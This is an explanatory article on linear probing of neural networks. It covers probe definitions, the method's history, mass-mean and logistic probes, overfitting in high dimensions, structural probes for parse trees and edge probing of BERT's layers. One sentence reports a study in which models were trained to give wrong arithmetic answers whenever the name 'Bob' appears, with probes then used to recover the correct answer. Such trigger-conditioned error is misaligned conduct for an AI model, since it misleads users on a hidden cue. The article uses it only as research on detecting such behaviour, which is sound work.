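# Linear probing of neural networks: how it works and what probe accuracy shows

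## What a probe is and what it was meant to find out

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. People define and label the property beforehand, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or whether a statement is true. Researchers run text through the network, which is already trained and stays frozen, and give the probe only the activations. If the probe predicts the labels well on text it was not trained on, researchers usually conclude that the network "encodes" the property.

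Probes differ in what they can compute. For each class, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, then picks the class with the largest result. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) probe has one or more hidden layers of its own and can compute non-linear functions. Both kinds are common. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what language models learn about syntax and found 147 studies that used probing.

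### Layers, vectors and tokens

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers are called activations, and the list is called an activation vector. The activation vector for a word or text at a given layer is called the network's representation of it at that layer.

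A language network first splits text into pieces called tokens. Many words are a single token, but a rarer word can be split into several. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network then looks up a starting vector for each token, and later layers adjust that vector based on the surrounding text. In their account, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Each token therefore has one vector at every layer, so ten tokens in a network with a starting layer and twelve more layers give 130 vectors. A researcher can train a probe on the vectors from any layer.

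Two networks from 2018, ELMo and BERT, appear throughout the probing literature. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a word-embedding layer, which gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, and two contextual layers above it. One half of each contextual layer reads the sentence from left to right and the other half from right to left. BERT, from Google, has 12 layers in its smaller version and 24 in its larger one. Its designers hid some of the words in each training text and trained the network to fill them in, so its vector for a word can reflect the text on both sides. BERT and its variants account for 58% of all the results that Graichen and colleagues collected, so much of what people believe about probing comes from one family of models. Today's text-generating models also have many layers, with a vector for each token at every layer, but they learn to predict the next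 token, and their vector for a word reflects only that word and what came before it.

"Token" also has an older sense in linguistics, where a word type is a distinct word in the vocabulary and a word token is one occurrence of it. "The dog saw the cat" has five word tokens and four word types, since "the" occurs twice. The distinction matters for probing because many properties depend mostly on the type ("cat" is nearly always a noun), and a probe can predict those well from the word alone.

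### The labels that probes predict

Most probing studies of language take their labels from linguistics. The sentence "Marie Curie told the students that she had isolated radium" can illustrate the common ones.

- Part of speech is the grammatical class of a word: "told" is a verb and "students" a noun.
- A constituent is a group of words that forms a grammatical unit, such as the noun phrase "the students".
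- A dependency is a labelled link from one word to another that it modifies or completes, such as the link that makes "radium" the object of "isolated".
- A named entity is a name together with its kind: "Marie Curie" is a person.
- A semantic role is the part that someone or something plays in an event. Marie Curie is the agent of the telling, and would still be the agent in "the students were told by Marie Curie", where she is no longer the grammatical subject.
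- Coreference holds between expressions that pick out the same thing, here "she" and "Marie Curie".

To train a probe, researchers need many examples with labels of this sort. They fit the probe on some of the examples, the training data, and score it on others that they held out, because a classifier with enough parameters can memorise its training examples. The score is usually accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly.

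Training a probe usually minimizes its cross-entropy loss. The probe gives each possible label a probability, and the loss on one example is −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The loss is 1 bit if p is 0.5, about 0.15 bits if p is 0.9, and about 6.6 bits if p is 0.01. The cross-entropy is the average loss over all examples. Unlike accuracy, it distinguishes a probe that gives the correct label a high probability from one that gives it only slightly more than the other labels.

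### A formal definition

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) uses notation that will be useful later. The original model f, trained on an original dataset D_O of pairs (x, y), maps an input x to an output y. Its representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). A probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, and researchers train and test it on a separate probing dataset D_P of pairs (x, z). In Belinkov's example, f predicts the sentiment of a text, and g predicts parts of speech from one of f's layers.

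The result of the experiment is then

PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P)

where PERF is accuracy or some other measure of performance. Written like this, the score plainly belongs to four things at once. A different kind of probe can change it, and so can a larger or easier probing dataset, with the network exactly as it was. The original dataset matters too. If two networks differ in design and also in what they read during training, a gap between their probe scores cannot be put down to the design. People nonetheless tend to report the number as a fact about f, and a large part of the later dispute over probing is about how to separate f's contribution from the rest.

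### Where the method came from

The first studies of this kind used static word vectors, which represent each word form with one fixed vector. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on six kinds of these vectors, across seven languages, to predict part of speech, grammatical case, gender, number, tense and the word's place in the dependency structure. Köhn wanted a finer test of word vectors than adding them to a large system and checking whether it improved. With one popular kind of vector, the classifier predicted the part of speech correctly 94.4% of the time. Köhn also shows that static vectors cannot always reveal a word's tense. The tense of "put" depends on the sentence, but its vector is always the same, so no classifier given only the vector can get every occurrence right.

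In the same year Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, asked whether the vector for a country's name holds facts about the country. They trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) to predict entries in Freebase, a public database, and tested it on countries left out of training. Its accuracy on yes-or-no facts was 0.90, compared with 0.86 for always guessing the more common answer and 0.96 for a model given the Freebase entries themselves as input.

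In 2016 several groups moved on to the vectors that networks compute for whole sentences and at intermediate layers. Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight, in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of a translation network that was not designed to represent syntax. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, likened their approach to the decoding of human brain activity. They kept the vocabulary of their sentences nearly constant and varied who did what to whom, so that the words alone would not reveal the answer. A classifier on averaged word vectors always detected correctly whether "school" occurred in a sentence, but its accuracy was at chance (48%) when the task was to detect whether the school was the agent. The same kind of classifier reached 91%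 on the agent task with vectors from Skip-Thought, a network that reads words in order.

The current sense of the word "probe" comes largely from a 2016 paper on image recognition by Alain and Bengio, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier to one layer after another of a trained network and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points, which take readings without disturbing what they measure.

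Researchers then developed standard sets of probing tasks. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether sentence vectors encode a sentence's length, its words and their order. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, extended this to ten tasks with 100,000 training sentences each, including predicting sentence length, the depth of the parse tree and whether the two halves of the sentence had been swapped. They used an MLP probe for their main results because they reasoned that a network might store some properties non-linearly.

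### What people concluded from the scores

Some of these papers drew much stronger conclusions from a high score than others did, and their wording tended to hide the difference. Belinkov notes that terms like "quality", "readability" and "usability" often appear without a definition.

At a minimum, a successful probe shows that information about the property is present. Alain and Bengio describe a probe as a way to ask whether a part of the model contains any information about a given factor. But that information may be indirect. Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier on word vectors that was good at predicting countries' telephone calling codes. The vectors contained information about where countries are, which is enough to guess a code roughly, because codes beginning with 2 belong to Africa and codes beginning with 4 to western and northern Europe. The same method did worse than the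 baseline on the ISO standard's numeric country codes, which are assigned in roughly alphabetical order.

A stronger conclusion is that the property is easy to read. Conneau and colleagues call such information "readable", and Ettinger and colleagues call it "extractable". Köhn explains this geometrically. A linear classifier divides the space of vectors into one convex region per class, so high accuracy means that the nouns, for instance, mostly lie in a single region. Information can be present without being easy to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain everything needed to find the lion, but a person can spot it quickly only in the photograph. A later layer of a network computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so it cannot add information about the input, but it can make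 that information easier for a linear classifier to use. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block Alain and Bengio tested.

The boldest conclusion drawn from a probe is that the network uses the property for its task. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained small networks to read arithmetic such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" one symbol at a time and give the result. One strategy is to work out the inner bracket separately, holding 8 after reading "three" and subtracting it from a stored 10 once the bracket closes. Another is to keep a running total, which is already 2 after "three". The two strategies require different numbers in memory at each step. The researchers trained probes, which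 they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict those numbers from the network's activations. The results fit the running total better, and the researchers concluded that the network follows a strategy of that kind.

Testing two explicit hypotheses against each other gives better evidence than a single high score, but it still does not establish that the network uses the information, because activations can carry information that serves no purpose. Adi and colleagues represented sentences by the plain average of their word vectors and trained a classifier to sort these averages into eight bands of sentence length. It reached 45% to 65% accuracy, against 20% for always guessing the most common band, and replacing every word with a random one barely lowered the score. The average carries information about length only as a by-product. The values in word vectors scatter around zero, so they cancel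 out more as more of them are averaged, and the resulting vector is smaller in magnitude. To find out whether a network depends on the information a probe finds, researchers need to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

Adi and colleagues also drew conclusions from low scores. The basic premise of their method is that if they cannot train a classifier to predict a property from a representation, then the representation does not encode that property, or at least not in a useful way. The qualification is needed because a probe can fail for reasons that have little to do with the network. The probe may be too simple for the form in which the information is stored, or have too few examples to learn from.

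A result from Conneau and colleagues shows that a low probe score can be misleading. They trained a probe to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. It was right 91.6% of the time on simple averages of word vectors, but only 17.5% of the time on vectors from one of their auto-encoders, a network trained to compress a sentence into a vector and then reproduce the sentence from it. It would be odd if a network that has to reproduce the words kept so few of them, and the researchers suggest that the information is there in a complicated form that their MLP probe could not easily read. That is probably right, but it may not be the full explanation. Adi and colleagues had pointed out that the decoder, the half of an auto-encoder that writes the sentence, may predict words well enough that the vector can carry less information. The low score is compatible with both explanations, and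 establishes only that this probe, with this much training data, did not reliably identify the words.

Probes usually get high scores. Graichen and colleagues examined 147 studies that used probes, and 85% reported recovering syntactic information. The success rate hardly varied between kinds of syntax, whereas tests of the models' output gave clearly better results on some kinds, such as agreement, than on others, such as negation. Part of the 85% may come from a tendency to publish positive findings. But if probes succeed about equally often where models do well and where they do badly, success alone is a poor guide to what a model can do with the information.

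Suppose a linear probe trained on one of BERT's middle layers predicts the correct part of speech for 97% of held-out words. What can we conclude about BERT from that accuracy?

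## How a linear probe is trained and scored

The answer depends partly on how the researchers got 97%. They had to choose the examples, the layer, how to fit the probe and which data to score it on. If these choices are poor, a probe can score well on activations that hold nothing of interest.

### From text to vectors

Researchers start with labelled examples. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark made statements by filling in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so they knew which ones to label true. They used simple, uncontroversial facts that the network very likely knew, because a probe cannot find a fact that the network never learned.

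The researchers then run each text through the frozen network. If fitting the probe also changed the network's weights, the score would apply to the altered network instead of the original. Freezing also means that each text has to go through the network only once, because the researchers can save the vectors and fit as many probes to them as they like.

Researchers have to decide which vectors to save. For part of speech, the natural choice is the vector of the word itself, and if the network splits the word into several tokens, researchers often average their vectors. They can also average over a longer span, such as a noun phrase. For a property of a whole statement, they can average over all its tokens or pick one. In a model that processes text from left to right, that token has to be the last one in the statement or a later one.

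Marks and Tegmark chose their token by experiment. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in a false statement ("The city of Chicago is in Canada") and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one vector at a time with the matching vector from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Replacing vectors had an effect in three places: at the city's name, at the statement's last word and the full stop after it, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The researchers used the full stop for their probes. When they used the last word, the vectors sometimes grouped by the word itself, with statements ending in "China" close together whether they were true or false.

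After this stage, each example consists of a label and a vector h of d numbers. For the smaller BERT, d is 768.

### Fitting the weights

A linear probe turns h into a probability for each class:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

For each class, the matrix A has a row of d weights and b has one constant. Multiplying a class's row by h and adding its constant gives the class's score, s_k. The softmax function, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With 768-dimensional vectors and 17 parts of speech, the probe has 17 × 769 = 13,073 numbers to learn.

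Training a probe means finding the A and b that minimize cross-entropy on the training examples. This is the logistic regression that Gupta and colleagues used. Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

With two classes, only the difference between the two scores matters, and the formula becomes

p(true) = σ(w · h + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

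The probe predicts "true" when w · h + c is above zero, where w is the difference between the two rows of A and c is the difference between the two constants. The boundary between the two predictions is therefore a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. It is perpendicular to w, which researchers call the probe's direction.

### The difference between class means

There is a simpler way to get a direction, with no search at all. Average the vectors of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

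θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new example is θ · h, and the threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two means. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe.

In a small example, six statements have two-dimensional vectors. The true ones are at (4, 2), (6, 2) and (8, 5), with a mean of (6, 3). The false ones are at (1, 1), (3, 4) and (5, 4), with a mean of (3, 3). Subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives θ = (3, 0), so a statement's score is 3 times its first coordinate. The point halfway between the means is (4.5, 3), which gives a threshold of 3 × 4.5 = 13.5.

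| Vector | Label | Mean-difference score (threshold 13.5) | Corrected score (threshold 6.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | true | 12 (wrong) | 9 |
| (6, 2) | true | 18 | 18 |
| (8, 5) | true | 24 | 13.5 |
| (1, 1) | false | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | false | 9 | −4.5 |
| (5, 4) | false | 15 (wrong) | 4.5 |

The mean difference classifies four of the six points correctly, an accuracy of 67%. It misclassifies the other two because the vectors also vary with something other than truth. Within each class, points with a large first coordinate tend to have a large second coordinate, as if another property of the text shifted them along a diagonal.

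Marks and Tegmark correct for this by using Σ⁻¹θ as the direction, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors after subtracting each class's mean from its vectors. Σ records how the coordinates vary together within a class. In the example, its rows are (8/3, 2) and (2, 2), so Σ⁻¹θ is (4.5, −4.5). The new score subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels most of the diagonal movement and puts all six points on the correct side.

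The corrected direction predicts better but describes less accurately how truth changes the vectors. Going from false to true moves the average vector along the first coordinate only, while the corrected direction is tilted by 45 degrees. Logistic regression tilts for the same reason. Marks and Tegmark prove that its direction matches Σ⁻¹θ when data is unlimited and both classes have the same covariance. They therefore use the corrected direction for held-out examples from the same dataset and the plain difference for new datasets, where the other property may vary differently.

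In their experiments, the plain mean difference was about as accurate as logistic regression on new datasets for the two larger LLaMA-2 models, and less accurate for the smallest. It had a larger effect than logistic regression when they added each probe's direction to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while the model was judging false statements. They scored this effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. With probes trained on the city statements, the mean difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In the 70-billion-weight model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to make systematic arithmetic errors whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt, then probed for the correct answer. Of the methods they compared, a mean-difference classifier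 generalised best.

### Why training accuracy is worthless in high dimensions

The accuracies in the table come from the same six points that determined the direction. A perfect score on six points is at least mildly surprising in two dimensions, but it would be meaningless in thousands.

If three points in a plane are not all on one line, a straight line can separate the two labels however they are assigned. The same holds for up to d + 1 points in d dimensions, as long as the points are in general position, meaning here that none lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. A probe separates the labels if its weights w and constant c satisfy w · h + c = 1 for every example with one label and w · h + c = −1 for every example with the other. Each example gives one linear equation, and there are d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant, so with at most d + 1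 examples in general position the equations always have a solution.

A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional vectors has 4,097 parameters, one weight per dimension plus a bias. With only 1,000 training sentences, it has more parameters than sentences, so it can fit every label even if the researchers assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The main exception is when two sentences have identical vectors but different labels.

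With more than d + 1 points, a hyperplane can no longer separate every possible labelling. In a plane, for example, no line can separate the corners of a square if opposite corners share a label. But most labellings remain separable until the number of points approaches 2(d + 1). With 8,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, the chance that a hyperplane separates random labels is about 98%. It falls to exactly one half at 8,194 points, which is 2(d + 1), and is practically zero at 9,000.

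### What a useful score requires

Since a probe can fit anything, researchers have to limit how it fits and test it on examples it has not seen. A common limit is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

average cross-entropy + λ‖w‖²

Without the penalty, the weights of a logistic regression on separable data never converge, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss a little more. A larger λ makes the probe rely less on directions in which the examples barely differ. Researchers can also reduce the number of inputs to the probe. Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers in which some early layers had millions of activations, so they kept a random subset or averaged over positions in the image.

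It is harder to say how many examples are enough. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, show that common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. They adapt a formula from learning theory to bound the gap between a fitted probe's accuracy and that of the best probe of its kind. For 4,096-dimensional vectors, they calculate that 40,000 training examples keep this gap within 5 percentage points.

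The calculation miscounts the possible probes. It uses 2³² × 4,097, but 4,097 weights that can each take 2³² values allow (2³²)^4,097 combinations. With the correct count, the same formula gives about 73 million examples. Such formulas cover the worst case, and most probes need far fewer. The dataset sizes that Zhu and colleagues recommend gave reliable comparisons between probes in their experiments, so they may be useful as a rule of thumb. A more direct way to check whether there is enough data is to train the probe on growing portions of it and see whether held-out accuracy is still rising.

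The test set also needs to be large enough. If a probe gets 90% on 200 held-out examples, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, it is about 0.6 points.

Held-out examples are also of little use if they are nearly copies of the training examples. If "cat" occurs in both sets, a probe can get the test occurrence right just by recognising the word, without using any information the network added from context. Putting all occurrences of a word type on the same side of the split prevents this. It works well for nouns and verbs, but less well for classes such as articles, which have only a few members. Sentences made from templates pose a similar problem, because a random split leaves the same template, and often the same cities, on both sides. In a much harder test, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four",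 together with their "smaller than" counterparts, and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. On the two larger models, every type of probe they tried got more than 95% right.

Choosing the layer can also inflate a score. Researchers often fit a probe to every layer and report the best score. Suppose 40 probes guessed randomly and independently on the same 200 test examples. Their average accuracy would be 50%, but the best of them would typically reach about 58%. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but the best layer's score is still too high. Researchers avoid this by fitting the weights on a training set, choosing the layer and λ on a validation set, and using the test set only once, for the final score.

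### The case for and against linear probes

An MLP probe is trained and scored the same way, and it usually scores at least as high. The main reason to prefer a linear probe is that it can do little computation of its own. For example, a layer might record along one direction whether "Paris is in France" is true, and along another whether the sentence contains "not". The whole sentence is true if the claim is true and there is no "not", or if the claim is false and there is one. The four combinations form the corners of a square, with the true sentences at opposite corners, so a linear probe can get at most three of them right, while an MLP probe with a few hidden units can get all four. If a linear probe correctly judges new sentences with and without "not", it is therefore more likely that the network had already combined the two facts than if an MLP probe did so.

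This also shows what a linear probe can miss. Both facts are in the layer, and a later layer could combine them, but the linear probe would score at most 75% if the four cases were equally common. Some researchers argue for using the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the layer contains. In practice, the choice of probe may matter less for comparisons. Belinkov notes that in a few studies more complex probes scored higher but showed similar relative trends, although other measures can reverse the ranking.

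Another argument for linear probes is that they resemble the way the network uses its own activations. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) develops this into a theory of transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and most current text-generating models. A text-generating transformer multiplies the last layer's vector by a fixed matrix to score every possible next token. Its attention mechanism, which brings information from other tokens into a token's vector, also passes that information through fixed matrices. The theorem covers any property that a fixed linear step can read, meaning that for some w, w · h depends only on the property's value, whatever the rest of the text. If two texts share that value, w · h is the same for both, so their vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information this step reads about the property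 therefore lies in the same part of the space in every context.

The theorem explains less than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that a linear step can read the property, so it cannot show which properties are linearly readable. In a more informative experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output step. The network got about 95% of the validation examples right, while a linear probe on the same vectors that went into the MLP got about 20%. In other runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

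This supports the idea that a linear output step pushes a network towards linearly readable vectors. It also clearly shows a network using information that a linear probe mostly fails to find. The middle layers of ordinary transformers are also read non-linearly, because each layer contains an MLP and attention selects which tokens to draw on by multiplying vectors by each other. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not cover properties the network uses to select tokens. The argument is therefore strongest for the last layer and weaker for the middle layers that most probing studies examine.

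A network may also make no use of a property that a linear probe can read. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) give a simple proof in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*. Two groups of inputs can be perfectly separable at one layer, and a later layer can multiply the difference between them by zero.

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had Ministral 3 8B evaluate 256 nested expressions such as "((True and False) or (True xor True))", writing out the result of each part in turn. Any labelling of 256 vectors is separable in a space as large as the model's, so they calculated how many randomly chosen dimensions were needed to separate the "true" cases from the "false" ones, with fewer dimensions meaning greater separability. For each part of an expression, separability rose sharply just before the model wrote the result,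 then fell, and rose again, though less, when the model needed that result for a larger part. The accuracy of linear probes stayed high long after the first peak, so high accuracy may reflect information left over from an earlier step.

### A structural probe for parse trees

Some properties do not fit a classifier that takes one vector and returns one label. For example, the dependencies in a sentence link all its words into a parse tree. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the whole tree at once, using distances between words.

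The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Chef" is one link away from "was", because it is the chef who was out of food. "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree. We can reconstruct the tree from the distances between all pairs of words by linking the words at distance 1.

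The structural probe is a matrix B that maps each word's vector h to a new vector Bh. The probe's estimate of the distance between words i and j is the squared distance between their new vectors:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Training looks for the B that brings these estimates closest to the true tree distances d_T, over all pairs of words in all training sentences s:

min_B Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

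Dividing by |s|², the square of the sentence's length, keeps long sentences from dominating, because they have many more pairs.

Hewitt and Manning used the squared distance because it worked better in practice, and there is a geometric reason to expect this. If each link in a tree is one unit long and at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras two words k links apart have a squared distance of exactly k. Unsquared distances cannot match even a simple tree in which one word is linked to three others. Each pair of those three would have to be 2 apart, with the central word exactly halfway between them, and one point cannot be the midpoint of all three pairs.

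To score the probe, the researchers connected the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total estimated distance and counted how many of the true links that tree contained. On newspaper text, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links from layer 15 of the larger BERT and 77.0% from ELMo's first contextual layer. Linking each word to the next recovered 48.9%. The best baseline, which passed ELMo's word embeddings through a contextual layer with random weights, recovered 59.8%. A similar probe, which used the squared length of Bh to estimate how deep a word is in the tree, correctly identified the word at the top of the tree about 90% of the time in BERT.

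Hewitt and Manning concluded that both networks embed whole parse trees in their vectors. They also found that giving the matrix B more than 64 or 128 output dimensions did not improve the results. But B is much larger than an ordinary linear probe. A full matrix for 1,024-dimensional vectors has more than a million weights. Although B is a linear map, the estimated distance is a quadratic function of the original vectors.

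In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined where structural probes make errors. They trained structural probes, and an extended version that also predicts the direction and type of each syntactic link, on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They tested the probes on ordinary English and on 80,000 sentences built to vary one factor at a time.

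The probes made more mistakes when linked words were further apart. In simple sentences with adverbs between the subject and the verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The probes also struggled with links deep in the tree, and at a depth of ten they did no better than distances between the raw activations. Accuracy hardly depended on how predictable the words were, which suggests that the probes were not just relying on familiar word combinations.

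Nearby nouns caused the most striking errors. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the extended probe tended to link the verb to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and it produced more wrong parses than correct ones. It did worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. People make similar mistakes about agreement, but rarely in sentences this short. Overall, the probes still did far better than the raw activations or a baseline that used only word order.

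Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probe may learn to favour short distances. The models may store syntax in a form that no linear map can recover, or may not represent it accurately. The direction in which a model processes text probably matters as well. Mistral and Llama work from left to right, so the vector for "mouse" is fixed before the verb appears, and any record of the link has to be in the verb's vector. BERT processes text in both directions, and its errors with nearby nouns were somewhat milder.

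## How BERT's layers were found to follow the order of a language-processing pipeline

Hewitt and Manning read parse trees from layer 15 of the larger BERT, a little past the middle of the network. In the same year, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that other linguistic properties are also associated with particular layers, at least on average, and that these layers follow the order in which older language software analyzed the properties.

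### The classical pipeline

Before neural networks became standard, programs that analysed text usually worked in stages, each building on the output of earlier ones. Given the sentence "Marie Curie told the students that she had isolated radium", a tagger would first label each word with its part of speech. A parser would then use the tags to work out the grammar, for instance that "told", being a verb, should have a subject. Another program would mark "Marie Curie" as a person's name. A semantic role labeller would use the parse to work out who told whom, and a coreference system would use the name label to help link "she" to "Marie Curie".

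The weakness of this design is that later stages build on earlier mistakes and cannot correct them. If the tagger labels "told" as a noun, the parser has no main verb to work with.

BERT's design has no separate pipeline stages. It learned from ordinary text without linguistic labels, and nothing in its training required it to identify parts of speech before resolving coreference. If its layers follow the pipeline's order anyway, that would be evidence that the order reflects something about language and not only how engineers chose to build their software.

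### Edge probing

To compare part of speech with coreference, the researchers needed probes that were as similar as possible across tasks. They used edge probing, which all three had helped to develop with a larger group. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) describes the method in full.

Edge probing treats every task as labelling one or two spans, each a word or a run of neighbouring words. The name comes from graph theory, where an edge links two points. For semantic roles, one span is the verb and the other is the phrase whose role the probe must predict. In "Mary pushed John", the correct label for the pair "pushed" and "Mary" is agent.

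The suite's eight tasks include semantic proto-role labeling and relation classification. Proto-role labeling breaks up broad roles such as "agent" into separate properties, for example whether a participant was aware of the event or changed state because of it. Relation classification means identifying how two marked words are connected. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the pressure is the cause and the burst is the effect.

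| Task | Spans | Label | F1, word vectors only | F1, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | a word | noun, verb, … | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | a phrase | noun phrase, verb phrase, … | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | a word and the word it depends on | subject, object, … | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | a name | person, organisation, … | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | a verb and a phrase | agent, patient, … | 76.5 | 92.3 |
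| Coreference | two expressions | same thing or not | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles | a verb and a participant | aware, changed state, … | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | two words | cause and effect, … | 56.2 | 82.4 |

The scores are those that Tenney, Xia and colleagues report for the larger BERT. (They used two datasets for proto-roles, and the table has the larger one.) F1 combines precision P, the share of the probe's labels that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct labels that the probe gave:

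F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It suits these tasks better than plain accuracy because one pair of spans can have several labels at once, as with proto-roles.

Human annotators supply the spans, so the probe only has to label them. A parser also has to find which words are linked, which is harder, so its scores are not comparable with the probe's.

The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans. To predict the role of "Mary", it gets BERT's vectors for "pushed" and "Mary", so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors.

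The classifier is not a linear probe. It is a small non-linear network that works in four steps:

1. A matrix reduces each vector in a span to 256 numbers. If there are two spans, each has its own matrix.
2. The probe computes a weight for each token in the span and adds up the reduced vectors according to these weights, so that a span of any length becomes one vector.
3. An MLP with two layers takes the span vectors, joined end to end.
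4. A sigmoid function gives every possible label its own probability, independently of the other labels.

Tenney, Xia and colleagues meant this network to have limited power, but it is still much bigger than a typical linear probe. With the 1,024-dimensional vectors of the larger BERT, the two matrices in step 1 alone contain more than half a million weights. Like any MLP probe, it can also combine facts that a linear probe cannot. A high score therefore shows that this kind of probe can extract the property, but not whether a linear probe could.

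Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained these probes on frozen copies of BERT-base (12 layers) and BERT-large (24 layers), counting the context-free starting vectors as layer 0. The training data in the edge probing suite ranged from 2.1 million labelled words for part of speech to 6,900 labelled pairs for relations.

### Mixing weights and their centre of gravity

The obvious way to locate a property is to train a probe on each layer separately and pick the best. But the information may be spread over several layers, and a later layer can lose something that an earlier one had. The researchers therefore let each probe draw on many layers at once. Before the four steps above, the probe blends a token's vectors from all layers into one:

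h_i = γ Σ_ℓ s^(ℓ) h_i^(ℓ)

Here h_i^(ℓ) is the vector of token i at layer ℓ, and the sum runs from layer 0 to the top layer L. The mixing weights s^(0) to s^(L) come from a softmax, so they add up to 1, and the number γ scales the result. The probe learns the weights and γ separately for each task. A large weight on a layer suggests that the layer is useful for the task.

The centre of gravity sums up the weights in one number:

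E_s[ℓ] = Σ_ℓ ℓ · s^(ℓ)

If a network with four layers has mixing weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 at layers 0 to 4, the centre of gravity is 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.5.

This number can mislead. If all five weights were 0.2, the centre of gravity would be 2, which looks like a location even though no layer matters more than any other. The researchers therefore also measured how far the weights are from being equal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution:

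K(s) = Σ_ℓ s^(ℓ) log((L + 1) s^(ℓ))

K is 0 when all the weights are equal and grows as they concentrate on fewer layers. A centre of gravity is informative only if K is well above 0, and even then it could fall between two separate peaks in the weights.

Another reason for caution is that a layer with small vectors needs a larger weight to contribute as much as the others, as Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*. The size of BERT's vectors, however, changes little from layer to layer.

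### Cumulative scoring and the expected layer

Mixing weights show what a probe draws on when it has every layer, but not how many layers it needs. For that, the researchers trained a series of probes for each task. The probe P^(0) gets only layer 0, P^(1) gets a blend of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to P^(L), which gets everything. The differential score of a layer is the improvement that comes from adding it:

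Δ^(ℓ) = Score(P^(ℓ)) − Score(P^(ℓ−1))

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements:

E_Δ[ℓ] = Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ^(ℓ) / Σ_ℓ Δ^(ℓ), with both sums running from ℓ = 1 to L

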